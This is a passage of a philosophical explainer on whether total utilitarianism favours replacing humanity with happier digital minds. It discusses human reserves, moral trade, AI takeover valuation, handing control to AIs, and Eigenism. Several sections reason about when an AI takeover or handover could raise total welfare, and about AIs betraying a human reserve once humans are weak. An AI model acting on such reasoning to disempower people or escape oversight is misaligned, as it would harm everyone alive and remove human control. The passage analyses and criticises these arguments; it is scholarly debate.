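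## What reasons could a utilitarian have to leave humans a reserve?

A reserve by itself lowers total welfare, so a total utilitarian needs another reason to leave one. One reason is that total utilitarianism might be false. Another is that humans might be able to stop the project or help it along, in which case leaving them a reserve could increase total welfare on balance. The utilitarian might also have promised a reserve at a time when the promise was useful.

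### Does doubt about utilitarianism favour a reserve?

Few people who are drawn to total utilitarianism are certain of it, and Shulman and Bostrom think this moral uncertainty affects how we should divide resources. Some ways of handling this uncertainty imply that we should give super-beneficiaries everything even if we think that is probably a mistake. Shulman and Bostrom find it more plausible that we should set something aside for existing humans even if we think it would probably be better not to.

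*Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology* (Greaves and Ord, 2017) compares several rules for acting when you are unsure which moral theory is true. One is to follow the theory you think is most likely. Suppose you think total utilitarianism is 40% likely to be true, and that six other theories, on which replacing humanity is seriously wrong, are each 10% likely. Under this rule you would replace humanity, even though you think there is a 60% chance that this is a terrible mistake.

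Greaves and Ord prefer to treat moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts. We lock a bicycle even when a thief probably won't come, because locking it takes little effort compared with the loss if it were stolen. Similarly, they would weight each moral theory's verdict by how likely the theory is and how much is at stake if it is true, then choose the option with the highest expected value.

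Under this rule, even a small credence in total utilitarianism can outweigh a very strong objection to killing people. Suppose you have 1% credence in total utilitarianism and 99% in a theory that ignores beings who don't exist yet and counts the death of each person now alive as a billion times as bad as total utilitarianism counts the loss of one life. Killing eight billion people then has an expected loss equivalent to about 8 × 10^18 lives. Leaving humans the Milky Way loses 10^47 lives if total utilitarianism is true, which is 10^45 in expectation, or over 10^26 times as much. The rule would favor leaving the reserve only if your credence in total utilitarianism were below about one in 10^28. Even if humans kept only the sunlight that falls on Earth, the expected loss from sparing them would be over half a million times the expected loss from killing them.

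Greaves and Ord show that this pattern is quite general. As populations grow, adding one happy person raises the average by less and less but raises the total by as much as before. Once populations are large enough, the total view therefore decides the matter at any credence above zero, even if average utilitarianism and most other theories disagree with it. They get a similar result when people now alive must make sacrifices to settle other planets. They have some sympathy with readers who take this as a reason to reject the expected-value rule.

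Their analysis leaves out theories, such as Bader's, on which some populations are incomparable. It also covers only how good outcomes are, not duties such as the duty not to kill. Someone could add a theory on which killing is infinitely bad, and then even a tiny credence in it would outweigh 10^47 lives. But that would protect humans only by basing what we do on a different unlikely theory.

### How much does each theory have at stake?

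The calculation above measures two theories in the same unit, but neither theory provides a way to do that. Greaves and Ord give the example of choosing between 4 people with a welfare of 50 each and 16 people with 25 each. The larger population has 200 more in total, but its average is 25 lower. If you are evenly split between the total and average views, the larger population seems better. But you could multiply all the average view's numbers by a million without changing how it ranks any populations, and then the smaller population would seem far better.

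One solution is to apply the zero-one rule to theories instead of people, so that the worst available option scores 0 on each theory and the best scores 1. Suppose the options are to give everything to humans, to give everything to super-beneficiaries, or to give humans 0.01% and super-beneficiaries the rest. On Shulman and Bostrom's estimates, the split scores 0.9999 on the total view and about 0.9 on an ordinary human view. It has the highest expected score if your credence in the total view is between about 9% and 99.99%. If your credence is only 1%, humans should get everything, whereas the same credence was enough to justify killing everyone when value was counted in lives.

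Oddly, the scores under this method depend on which other options are available. Suppose humans could no longer take everything. Replacement would then score 1 on the total view and 0 on the human view, and the split would score the reverse, so you should replace humanity if your credence in the total view is above 50%. It is hard to see why losing an option you wouldn't have chosen should matter so much. Greaves and Ord count this dependence as a disadvantage of such methods. They also point out that the zero-one rule works only for theories that set a limit on value.

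### Could moral theories bargain with each other?

Another approach is to imagine a parliament in which each moral theory has delegates in proportion to your credence in it. Total utilitarian delegates with 1% of the seats can't win by insisting that the stakes are enormous. They have to offer the other delegates something in exchange for distant galaxies. This may not be difficult, since many of the others care little about them.

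What the delegates will accept depends on what happens if they don't agree. Suppose the alternative is a lottery in which each side's chance of getting its way equals your credence in its theory. If you give the total view and the human view equal credence, each side can expect half of what it wants. Both would prefer the split, which gives the utilitarians 99.99% of what they want and the human side 90%. The human side would hold out for more if your credence in its view were above 90%. The utilitarians would refuse the split if your credence in theirs were above 99.99%, though they might still agree to a smaller reserve.

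Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt studied a bargaining approach of this kind. They found it somewhat less prone than the expected-value rule to letting an unlikely theory determine what we do, but tentatively concluded that the expected-value rule is better overall.

The lottery is also an invented default. People who trade have a default, which is whatever happens if they don't trade, but *Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) observes that moral uncertainty has no equivalent. If the largest group of delegates got its way whenever negotiations failed, total utilitarians with 51% of the seats would have no reason to offer humans anything. Choosing the lottery means assuming that a theory deserves influence in proportion to its probability, which comes close to assuming that humans deserve a share.

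None of these methods helps if the person or AI choosing is certain that total utilitarianism is true. They would have nothing to hedge against, so they would need a reason that holds even if the theory is true.

### Can a reserve pay for itself?

Baum and Owe suggest that a reserve would also hedge against practical failure. An AI told to maximise happiness might misunderstand and fill the universe with smiley faces, which would be worth nothing. With a reserve, there would at least still be life on Earth.

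A reserve that only preserved some human lives if the optimisation failed would be worth little to a total utilitarian. A Milky Way full of biological humans would contain about 10^26 lives, compared with the 10^47 it could support if the optimisation worked, so keeping the galaxy as insurance makes sense only if the chance of success is below about one in 10^21. The reserve would be worth far more if the people in it made success more likely, for instance by noticing the mistake and correcting it. Since the Milky Way is a hundred-billionth of the total resources, keeping it would be worthwhile if doing so raised the chance of success by more than one in a hundred billion. Baum and Owe acknowledge that some failures would also destroy the reserve's boundary, in which case it would protect nothing.

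A similar calculation applies to war. People might fight over whether to build technology that could replace them, or over whose version to build. Baum and Owe note that the world has about 13,400 nuclear weapons, and that the worst kind of war could leave no one to use the rest of the universe. If offering humans the Milky Way lowered the chance of such a war by more than one in a hundred billion, a total utilitarian should offer it, even if they were certain of their theory and gave no weight to anyone else's.

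A utilitarian has to concede less to accept this argument than to accept the one from moral uncertainty, because the reserve increases the expected total. But the reserve would settle only one possible quarrel, and people could still fight over where to put the boundary or what to maximise beyond it. The argument also gives utilitarians a reason to placate humans only while humans could start a war that mattered.

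### What could each side gain from a trade?

Ord defines moral trade as trade that is "made possible by differences in the parties' moral views". In one of his examples, Victoria cares most about animals and Paul about global poverty. She agrees to give 1% of her income to the poor if he becomes a vegetarian. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other values more, and both think the world is better as a result.

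In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Moorhouse and MacAskill describe a trade much like Bostrom's reserve. People with common-sense values turn the Milky Way into their utopia, while total utilitarians get every other galaxy within reach. The trade could happen even if one group is much smaller than the other. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare the smaller group to a millionaire who wants every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He owns a tiny share of the world's wealth, but he can buy most of the coins because few other people want them as much. Total utilitarians might acquire distant galaxies in the same way.

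Whether humans gain from such a deal depends on what they would have without it. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that 0.01% of the resources would be about 90% as good for humans as all of them, so humans would lose by accepting that share if they could easily keep everything. If the alternative is a struggle in which the winner takes everything, humans should prefer the 0.01% split if their chance of winning is below about 90%, and utilitarians should prefer it if the humans' chance is above 0.01%. If humans would settle for the Milky Way, utilitarians would gain from the deal even if humans had only a two in a hundred billion chance of winning.

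The gains also depend on humans wanting things that a single galaxy can provide. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that two groups can gain much from trade if both always want more resources and want to use them in very different ways. Someone who wants as many human descendants as possible loses something with every galaxy given up. Great wealth might make such wishes more common, because people who have satisfied their other desires turn to those they can never fully satisfy. They might collect galaxies for their own sake, or want more galaxy-sized works of art than a rival has. A utilitarian would therefore do better to negotiate early, while humans still consider one galaxy enough.

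Trade also creates a motive to bluff. Ord points out that Victoria has to trust that Paul wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway, which is hard even for Paul to know. He also worries that someone who doesn't care about animals might start eating meat, hoping others will pay him to stop. Similarly, humans who never intended to leave the Solar System could announce plans to settle a million galaxies and demand compensation for cancelling them.

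Finally, a moral trade only has to look like an improvement to the parties who make it, and super-beneficiaries who don't exist yet can't negotiate. Baum and Owe accept that this limits how fair any agreement among humans could be, and suggest that the best we can do may be to appoint someone to represent them. A total utilitarian would represent future super-beneficiaries fairly well, but might represent humans poorly.

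### How could threats and unequal power spoil the deal?

People can also get what they want by threatening to make things worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice threatens to mistreat many animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without her.

Total utilitarians are easy to extort because they care about suffering wherever it occurs. Suppose someone who controls one galaxy threatens to fill it with misery. If the same resources can produce equal amounts of misery and happiness, a utilitarian would give up as much as one other galaxy to prevent this. If they can produce a hundred times as much misery as happiness, a utilitarian might give up as many as a hundred. Someone in a human reserve could make such threats too, which gives utilitarians another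 reason to want some power to intervene there.

Refusing to negotiate might discourage threats, but any that people still carried out would cause real suffering. Moorhouse and MacAskill think that if bad things count for more than good ones, or take fewer resources to create, carrying out threats could wipe out most of the future's value while using only a small fraction of its resources. They say there is little public research on how to prevent this, partly because learning about threats could make people more likely to use them.

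Even without threats, trade can fail if too few people have power. A dictator has little reason to buy what they can take, and a small ruling group may include neither utilitarians nor anyone who represents ordinary humans. Majority rule could also prevent trade. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?* suggests that a majority might ban what a minority values most. It gives the example of MDMA and psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries have criminalised, although a hedonist might consider them the best goods money can buy. A human majority might ban hedonium in the same way, even in galaxies it had no plans to use.

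### Should utilitarians bind themselves in advance?

Suppose humans have an even chance of stopping a group of utilitarians from using anything beyond the Solar System. The utilitarians offer to leave them the Milky Way in exchange for their cooperation. If the humans expect the utilitarians to break the deal once they no longer need cooperation, the humans will refuse, and the utilitarians will have only an even chance of getting anything.

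If the utilitarians could make it impossible for themselves to break the agreement, the humans could safely accept it. The utilitarians would give up 10^47 lives in the Milky Way and gain about half of 10^58 in expectation, 50 billion times as many. It would therefore be right for them to bind themselves, even though keeping the agreement later would lower the total.

In an online exchange with Knutsson about replacement, Carl Shulman argued that utilitarians should want to change their outlook and bind themselves not to trample on everyone else, because they gain more from cooperation than from conflict. If changing their values is too hard, he said, they can avoid seeking unaccountable power, make their conduct more transparent, or hand power to people with less radical views. Shulman agreed with Bostrom that refusing to leave existing beings even one galaxy out of billions would be fanatical.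 He added that convinced consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, would have wanted to rule out such a refusal beforehand.

Shulman doesn't call himself a utilitarian, and a utilitarian could accept only part of his case. He would reject killing everyone for a small gain even if there were no practical reason against it. He gives more weight to contractarianism, which bases morality on terms that people could agree to, and to common-sense morality. Other participants in the exchange pointed out that this isn't a defence of utilitarianism. One also imagined a future in which nearly everyone is a utilitarian and someone invents a way to replace humans with happier beings. There would then be almost nobody to bargain with, and utilitarianism would favour humans voluntarily letting themselves be replaced.

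### What if nobody could resist?

Knutsson replied with the case of a totalitarian leader who has never promised anything, can kill and replace everyone except perhaps a few like-minded allies, and can safely ignore what anyone else wants. Knutsson questioned whether making a commitment at that point would lead to the best outcome. He also doubted that everyone who might gain such power could bind themselves, and it isn't enough if most people can.

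In response, Shulman said that even this leader might have reasons for restraint. The leader might be living in a computer simulation run to learn how civilisations behave and to decide how to treat them. The leader's choice might also be evidence about what similar dictators on other planets will do, including those with different values. If sparing a powerless minority here makes it more likely that distant dictators spare people who share the leader's values, restraint could increase the total. The leader's successors might meet aliens who care how they treated their own minorities. Bostrom uses the term "cosmic host" for powers that might dominate on the largest scale, such as simulators or advanced civilisations, and suggests that we may have reason to respect their norms.

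If the reward were as large as the reachable universe, even a tiny chance of it would justify giving up one galaxy. But we can't know what simulators or aliens want. They could just as easily penalise a civilisation for wasting a galaxy, and unless a reward for restraint is more likely than a penalty, the two possibilities cancel out. Knutsson also pointed out that the chance of being in a simulation might be too low, that scientists might discover that distant agents don't matter, and that the reasoning might contain a mistake, any of which could make killing everyone optimal after all.

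Shulman accepted that if the example rules out all these possibilities, a purely utilitarian dictator would commit atrocities. He concluded that the rest of us should prevent anyone like that from gaining so much power, and should start while we still can. (He thought this applied even more strongly to negative utilitarians, which Knutsson disputed.)

That is sensible advice, but it doesn't answer Knutsson's objection, which is about what makes an act right. Total utilitarianism applies to everyone's acts, including those of people who reject it or have never heard of it. Knutsson imagines a dictator who knows nothing about consequentialism and is about to kill everyone out of hatred. If happier beings would take their place and no alternative had a larger total of well-being, the theory implies that the dictator would be acting rightly. That verdict is the same even if committed utilitarians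 would have promised not to do this. Shulman's argument gives utilitarians good reason to become people who would never replace humanity, but someone who finds the verdict unacceptable still has to reject the theory.

### Would the bargain hold once humans are weak?

Ord notes that trust is a particular problem for consequentialists. If nobody can enforce a deal and breaking it wouldn't damage their reputation, keeping it would be wrong under most versions of consequentialism. A bargain over a reserve makes this problem about as bad as it could be, because humans do their part at the start, by letting the probes leave. The utilitarians then have to keep their side for billions of years, while humans become less and less able to object.

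Some of the usual remedies wouldn't work. Victoria can stop donating if she finds Paul eating a steak, but humans can't call back probes that have already reached other galaxies. Ord suggests that traders could put money in escrow and forfeit it if they cheat. Something similar might be possible if humans released galaxies in stages, but a century of delay would waste about 10,000 galaxies if the universe stays usable for a billion years. Humans could instead build a weapon that would ruin other galaxies if anyone invaded theirs, but that would bring back the problem of threats.

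Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about technology. They think superintelligent AI could make unbreakable contracts, which would remove the need for trust. Humans would still have to be sure that the AI enforcing the contract wasn't itself a total utilitarian that would betray them when it could. Moorhouse and MacAskill are also unsure whether a legal system that reliably prevented threats would be stable or acceptable to everyone.

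If humans and digital minds share political institutions, voters could also abolish the reserve. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that anyone who copies themselves might have to share their vote with the copies. This would stop digital minds from gaining a majority just by copying themselves, but if they already had a majority, they could change the rule.

Humans might also argue that communities may favour their own members, as states do when they spend more on citizens than on poorer foreigners. Shulman and Bostrom warn that people have used similar ideas to justify oppression. The argument might not help humans, since digital minds who work as our advisers or assistants could be socially closer to us than strangers on the other side of the world, and a digital majority could use it to favour digital minds. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, MacAskill said that nobody has a vision of how humans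 could live ethically alongside trillions of AI beings, and that he had "no clue what that good society looks like".

### Is it wrong to design minds that will honour the bargain?

Shulman and Bostrom suggest designing digital minds that want humans to keep their reserve, which might be the most reliable protection. They test such proposals with the principle that beings who differ only in how they came into existence have the same moral status. So anyone who objects to engineering children to want such things needs a reason to treat digital minds differently.

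Shulman and Bostrom mention two differences between designing a digital mind and engineering a child. First, a child would have had some character even if the parents had left its genes alone, whereas a programmer may have no neutral option. Someone has to decide what a digital mind will care about, and it seems reasonable to choose something with good consequences. Second, engineered children might have deeper inclinations that conflict with the ones their parents chose, and might sacrifice too much out of guilt. Designers may be able to avoid these problems by giving a digital mind a more unified character, or a mild concern for humans that rarely interferes with its other projects.

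These differences make the practice easier to defend, but they don't show that the minds' agreement makes the bargain fair. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that we could design digital minds to enjoy servitude and never complain, and that this might still be wrong. If designers can produce consent to almost any arrangement, the minds' consent is very little evidence that the arrangement treats them well.

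Respecting a human reserve would demand far less of digital minds than servitude would. With 99.99% of all resources, they could live extremely well, and most would never come near the reserve's boundary. A total utilitarian has no objection to designing their preferences if this increases welfare, because on that view consent matters only for its effects. People who think consent matters for its own sake are the most likely to object, and they may include many of the humans whose cooperation the utilitarian needs.

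## What if human survival and a vast future population cannot both be secured?

A bargain that gives humans a reserve assumes someone can guarantee both that humans survive and that the rest of the universe fills with welfare. People may instead have to choose which of the two to make more likely.

Utilitarians have often assumed that these aims coincide. In 2003, Bostrom estimated how many lives are lost with every second that colonisation is delayed, but he concluded that utilitarians should put reducing the risk of catastrophe ahead of developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and we could realistically change the date of colonisation only by years or decades, whereas a catastrophe that prevented colonisation would lose everything. He calculated that lowering that risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. If resources stay usable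 for a billion years, for instance, 1% of their value is worth a delay of 10 million years.

Bostrom called these catastrophes existential risks, meaning that they would wipe out intelligent life that began on Earth or permanently and drastically limit what it could achieve. An asteroid that killed everyone would qualify, but an AI that did so might not, because it could go on to settle the galaxies itself. Bostrom's figure therefore applies to AI only if little of value happens after humans die out.

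To see how much depends on this, let r be the value of a future run by AIs, as a fraction of the value of the future humans would otherwise have had. On the billion-year assumption, lowering the risk of an AI takeover by one percentage point is worth a delay of up to

10 million × (1 − r) years

If the AIs' future would be worthless, r is 0 and a delay of up to 10 million years is worthwhile. If it would be 99% as good as ours, a delay of up to 100,000 years is still worthwhile. If the AIs would experience more suffering than enjoyment, r is negative and an even longer delay is worthwhile. But if r is above 1, the AIs' future would be better than ours, and a total utilitarian should want the takeover to happen. The deaths of everyone now alive would make almost no difference to r.

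### Would AIs create less welfare than humans?

Matthew Barnett, who counts total utilitarianism among the moral views he finds most compelling, argues that it gives no clear reason to expect r to be below 1. He is discussing unaligned AIs, meaning AIs that don't share human preferences. A hedonist cares whether these AIs are conscious and a desire theorist cares whether they get what they want, but neither has any basic reason to care whether the AIs want what humans want.

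Barnett considers two reasons why a future shaped by human preferences might contain more welfare. The first is that unaligned AIs might not be conscious, though he sees little reason to think they are less likely to be conscious than aligned ones. An AI that wanted to make paperclips could enjoy making them, much as a person can enjoy owning an expensive watch. Consciousness also seems to have evolved separately in humans and octopuses, whose last common ancestor was a simple flatworm, which suggests it isn't a rare accident.

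The second reason is that humans might be more likely to create happy beings on purpose. Barnett thinks this is a weak argument, because few humans are total utilitarians. People are having fewer children, and they usually create other conscious beings in order to use them, as farmers do. Many would also rather leave wild places alone than cover them with computers full of happy minds. Unaligned AIs would have learned about morality from human writing and might lack some of these scruples. Barnett concludes that the value of aligning AIs is unclear under total utilitarianism and could well be close to zero, though he doesn't claim that AIs would do better.

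One commenter replied that Barnett writes mainly about what humans and AIs would consume, and so misses what matters most to a utilitarian who cares about scale. The commenter argued that nearly all the welfare in a large future would probably come from someone deliberately trying to create it. If resources used for this purpose produce 100 times as much welfare as resources used for anything else, humans who devote 10% of their resources to it would produce 10.9 times as much welfare as they would by devoting none. The commenter thinks the share could be higher, because people who want vast amounts of computation could buy it cheaply from those who don't.

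Barnett answered that an AI adds as much to total welfare by making itself happy as by making someone else happy. That is true, but selfish beings have little reason to create many others. Ten billion people who each owned two galaxies and enjoyed them enormously might still have far less total welfare than those galaxies could support.

Another commenter imagined a million sets of values that fit human moral concepts, including his own. Humans hold a thousand of these sets, his among them, and unaligned AIs hold a thousand drawn at random. If each group gives its sets equal weight, his values get a thousandth of the influence in a human future. In an AI future, they have only a one in a thousand chance of getting even that much. Since some humans are total utilitarians, a total utilitarian can reason in the same way. But the argument assumes that the AIs' values are a random draw. Barnett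 suspects that AIs could turn out more utilitarian than we are, and nobody has much evidence about this either way.

Like doubt about whether computers can feel, not knowing which future would be better is a reason to wait, because people could still hand over control later but could not reverse the choice if AIs had killed everyone. Suppose an AI future is equally likely to be worth half as much as a human one or one and a half times as much. Letting AIs take over immediately has the same expected value as never letting them. If people spent a century finding out which was true, and handed over control only in the better case, the expected value would rise by a quarter, while the delay would reduce it by one ten-millionth. Barnett objects that waiting keeps options open only for someone who trusts humans to choose well. Perhaps they would refuse to hand over control no matter what they learned.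 But on these numbers, a total utilitarian should wait if there is more than about one chance in 2.5 million that humans would hand over control if the AI future proved better.

### What about the people alive now?

Barnett thinks it would be terrible for AI to kill everyone, because of the harm to the people killed. But he points out that most people now alive will die of old age unless someone finds a way to prevent it, and that advanced AI might find one. So for someone who cares only about existing people, delaying AI also risks lives.

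About 60 million people die each year. If AI ended death from ageing and disease as soon as it arrived, delaying it by a year would lead to about that many deaths. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million people in expectation. That reduction would therefore justify a delay of about 16 months, compared with Bostrom's 10 million years.

These risks may not be small. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told the BBC that a 10% risk of human extinction "seems a not unreasonable estimate". A 10% risk amounts to 800 million expected deaths, about as many as occur in 13 years. People now alive should want a five-year pause if it would eliminate the risk, but not if it would only lower the risk from 10% to 9%. Barnett suggests that speeding up is the more pragmatic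 choice for people who put the risk below about 15%, but the size of the risk matters less than how much of it a delay would remove. He doubts that a pause would remove much.

He also cites a model by the economist Chad Jones. If people's welfare rises with the logarithm of what they consume, the wealth that AI could bring might justify a one-in-three chance of extinction. But if there is a limit to how much consumption can benefit a person, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk. If AI also lengthened lives, a large risk could be justified on either assumption, because longer life is the same kind of benefit as avoiding death.

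According to Barnett, many people who want to delay AI are really trying to preserve the human species. Someone with this aim might postpone a cure for ageing by a century to lower the risk of extinction by one percentage point, even though nearly everyone now alive would die in the meantime. Barnett rejects this as favouritism towards our own species. But a total utilitarian might accept the same delay without favouring our species if they thought an AI future would be even slightly worse than a human one.

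### Should humans hand over the decisions?

A utilitarian who doesn't want to gamble on unaligned AIs could try to build AIs with better moral judgement than ours and put them in charge. Matthew Adelstein, a utilitarian who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, defends this idea in *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), which he wrote while visiting Forethought.

Adelstein's main argument is that humans keep making terrible moral mistakes and often ignore good moral advice. He expects almost all future beings to be digital, and worries that humans would neglect their suffering, as most of us now neglect the suffering of wild animals. Even without a catastrophe, humans might waste nearly all of the future's potential value. He expects that if humans stay in charge, nobody will deliberately steer the future towards moral goals. He guesses that such a future would have less than 10% of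 the value of one guided by a compromise between reasonable moral theories, which would in turn have less than 10% of the value of one guided by the correct theory, if there is one.

He would hand over most critical decisions only when AIs meet six conditions:

- Alignment: there is strong evidence that they aren't hiding other motives.
- Philosophical aptitude: they want to find moral truths and sometimes reach conclusions that people haven't.
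- No lock-in: they remain willing to revise their values.
- Coherence: their preferences are stable and change only for good reasons.
- Intelligence: they are far better than us at making the decisions in question.
- Testing: they have done well with less important decisions, such as running a company.

If the handover happened early, he would also want a legal process that let humans take power back. Humans could keep the Solar System, much as in the proposals for a reserve.

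These conditions are stricter than his estimates of value alone would justify. If a future under human control has at most 1% of the value of the best future, an immediate handover with more than a 1% chance of achieving the best future would have a higher expected value, even if every failure killed everyone and left the universe empty. A total utilitarian can still justify the conditions because waiting loses so little value.

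That reasoning no longer holds if waiting might prevent the handover permanently. Suppose a century of testing would raise the chance of success from 50% to 90%, but people might use that time to ban the handover forever. If the chance of a ban were above about 45%, a total utilitarian with Adelstein's estimates should hand control to untested AIs now. Adelstein doesn't recommend this, but he says his argument should make us somewhat worried about short-term efforts to prevent a handover. He also says we should wait until we have solved alignment "or unless the alternative is worse". The worse one thinks human control is, the more often that exception applies, and he thinks it is very bad.

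It would also be hard to tell whether the AIs had met the second condition. Adelstein suggests asking professional philosophers to judge them, or requiring the leading AIs from several companies to agree. But philosophers disagree about population axiology, and AIs trained on much the same writing could share the same mistake. He compares a human veto over AI decisions to letting a beginner veto Magnus Carlsen's chess moves, but chess, unlike population axiology, has an agreed definition of winning.

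### Are utilitarians likely to take the gamble?

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026) warns that utilitarians who work at AI companies might risk human extinction on everyone's behalf. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum attributes the essay to Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety. In the essay's scenario, the public votes to limit the power of AIs and keep humans in control. Utilitarians who thought this would deprive future AIs of too much welfare might release AIs capable of disempowering humans, knowing that this could lead to our extinction.

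According to the essay, Bostrom's former institute at Oxford sometimes distinguished "x-risk", the risk to all intelligent life from Earth, from "hx-risk", the risk to humans. Replacement of humans by blissful AIs would be a disaster in terms of hx-risk but hardly in terms of x-risk. Barnett uses the same distinction to question whether utilitarians have reason to delay AI. One participant in *Discussion Thread*, an online debate about existential risk, was uneasy about building moral value into the definition of extinction, because people who disagree about what is valuable would then disagree about whether extinction had happened.

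AI Frontiers also claims that a large fraction of people who develop AI are utilitarians or lean heavily that way. Its evidence is mostly that senior staff, especially at Anthropic, have personal or professional ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Such ties don't show that they accept total utilitarianism. The essay acknowledges that perhaps none of them would endorse human extinction, but says they might still accept a risk of it. It also cites Adelstein as someone who wants to hand control to AIs, but leaves out his conditions, which would rule out releasing AIs that nobody had shown to be aligned.

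The essay's only numbers are estimates by Andrew Critch, a researcher at UC Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because they believe AIs will be morally superior and the universe will be better if they replace us. He estimates that about another 5% are comfortable with it because they believe AIs will be fitter to survive, a view closer to accelerationism. The essay doesn't explain how he reached these estimates. Someone could also believe AIs will be morally superior without being a utilitarian.

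Some people defend replacement openly. In *Can human extinction due to AI be justified as good*, an online discussion, one commenter points to Tännsjö's blissful robots but prefers Shulman and Bostrom's split. Another thinks dying out because of an AI we built would be better than most other ways of destroying ourselves, since the AI might preserve our knowledge. We can't infer from a few comments how common such views are.

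The public seems wary of creating possible successors. In a nationally representative survey of US adults in 2023, 69% supported a ban on sentient AI and 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, though 38% supported legal rights for sentient AI. In research with about 2,500 people in Britain and the United States, participants thought we need to prevent human extinction, but didn't generally see it as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that almost wipes us out. We can't tell from either result whether people would accept replacement by happier beings. Some may want to ban sentient AI to protect humans, and others to protect the AIs from suffering.

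### How did effective altruists respond?

The forum post *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's*, which shared the essay, calls it well informed and says effective altruists need an answer to it, though the poster doesn't share the essay's hostility to utilitarianism. One commenter replied that effective altruists are almost obsessively worried about human extinction. That worry is good evidence of what they are trying to do now, but weaker evidence of what they would do if they became convinced that AIs would have better lives than us, since some may want to prevent extinction mainly for the sake of the long-term future.

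The same commenter gave several reasons why a utilitarian might want humans to stay in control. AIs might be incapable of welfare, have more suffering than happiness, or fail to create a flourishing future. Another commenter argued that even someone who wanted to fill the universe with happy AIs would first have to solve alignment, because a misaligned AI would pursue arbitrary goals. A third wasn't convinced, and thought an AI told to maximise its own welfare might do so very well while wiping out humans. These replies all concern what AIs would be like, so they don't settle what a utilitarian should do if the AIs would be happier.

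The most fundamental complaint is that the essay takes impartiality to be wrong because it leads to a conclusion people dislike. Slave owners would also have disliked what impartiality required of them, so unpopularity alone isn't a good objection to a conclusion, particularly when the people judging it would lose by it, as all of us would here. But slave owners would have been objecting to the loss of a privilege that depended on harming others, and a person who objects to being killed so that someone happier can exist is asking for much less.

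### Would caring more about those close to us protect humans?

The alternative that AI Frontiers recommends is Eigenism, which gives up impartiality. Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes that an agent should weight each being's welfare, w, by how closely that being is connected to the agent, c, and then add up the results:

S = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + c₃w₃ + …

This is utilitarianism if c is 1 for everyone, and egoism if c is 1 for the agent and 0 for everyone else. Hendrycks prefers something in between, and measures connection by how much of the agent's identity another being carries. Identity here means a pattern of information that includes the agent's memories, values, relationships and projects. A close friend carries much more of it than a stranger does.

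When several beings carry the same piece of the pattern, they share the credit for it. In the simplified version of the theory, a piece that makes up 10% of the pattern and has a thousand carriers adds 0.01% to the connectedness of each. Hendrycks argues that this prevents replacement, because trillions of barely happy AIs would have little in common with us, and making more of them would only divide the credit for what they did share. He applies the same reasoning to governments, arguing that a mayor of Chicago shouldn't sell the city's parks to power a blissful supercomputer, because her job is to protect a particular community and the supercomputer isn't part of it.

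The formula works less well against super-beneficiaries. Carriers of each piece of the pattern split the credit equally, so the piece contributes its share of the pattern multiplied by its carriers' average welfare. Suppose 90% of a community's pattern is its own history, which only humans carry, and 10% is general knowledge that AIs also have. If every human has a welfare of 1, the total is 1. Replacing the humans with any number of AIs lowers the total to 0.01 if each AI has a welfare of 0.1, but raises it to 10 if each has a welfare of 100.

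Keeping some humans would be better still, because otherwise nobody would know the community's history. With these numbers, the best total is close to 10.9, and any mixture in which humans are less than about 9% of the population gives a higher total than replacing them entirely. Under Eigenism, the best choice would therefore be something like a small reserve of humans. If the AIs learned our history as well as we know it, even that reason for keeping humans would disappear.

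This is also a problem for Hendrycks's practical proposal, identity engineering. He wants AIs to build up private memories and projects with particular people, so that harming those people would damage part of the AI's own identity. But if an AI with a welfare of 100 shares a memory with a human whose welfare is 1, the average welfare of that memory's carriers is 50.5 while both are alive and 100 if the human dies. The AI would still have a reason to keep the human alive if it might otherwise lose the memory. Hendrycks says there may be better ways to measure connection, and a measure that didn't divide a memory's weight among its carriers could avoid this result, but it would also remove his defence against enormous numbers of barely happy AIs.

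*Dan Hendrycks' Moral Theory Is Very Implausible*, a post on Adelstein's blog, makes a related criticism and compares Eigenism to average utilitarianism. Under average utilitarianism, adding slightly less miserable people to a miserable population is an improvement because it raises the average. According to the post, splitting credit between copies has worse implications. If Bob is being tortured, making a million copies of him who are also being tortured adds nothing bad, because the copies share the concern already given to Bob.

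The post also denies that similarity matters morally. Two alien species might suffer equally, yet Eigenism tells us to care more about the one whose brains are more like ours. It also implies that a parent in a burning building should save a stranger's child over their own if the stranger's child is more like the parent. Even if our children resemble us, the post argues, we should help them for their sake, not because they are partly us.

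Hendrycks gives rough estimates of how much weight different beings should get. According to the post, they imply that you matter about 360 billion times as much as a foreign stranger, so a meal you enjoy could outweigh feeding everyone in India. A commenter on *Utilitarianism / Extinction / EA's* notes that the estimates give the family dog about 75% of the combined weight of all strangers from different cultures. Hendrycks calls the estimates illustrative, but they would have to change enormously to come close to what most people believe.

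The mayor example is persuasive without any of this, because she can owe something special to the residents of Chicago for putting her in charge of their city, whether or not they resemble her. That obligation would give officials a reason to keep the parks for humans even if a supercomputer could produce more welfare with the same resources. But it would no longer protect humans once most of the city's residents were digital minds.

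## How does this compare with other radical moral positions?

Total utilitarianism is one of several moral views on which the end of humanity could be good. Some people would welcome it because it would end suffering, and others because they think machines will be cleverer or better than we are. People at the opposite extreme would preserve the human species however much that harmed other minds, or would leave the whole universe as it is.

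### Would a negative utilitarian destroy the world?

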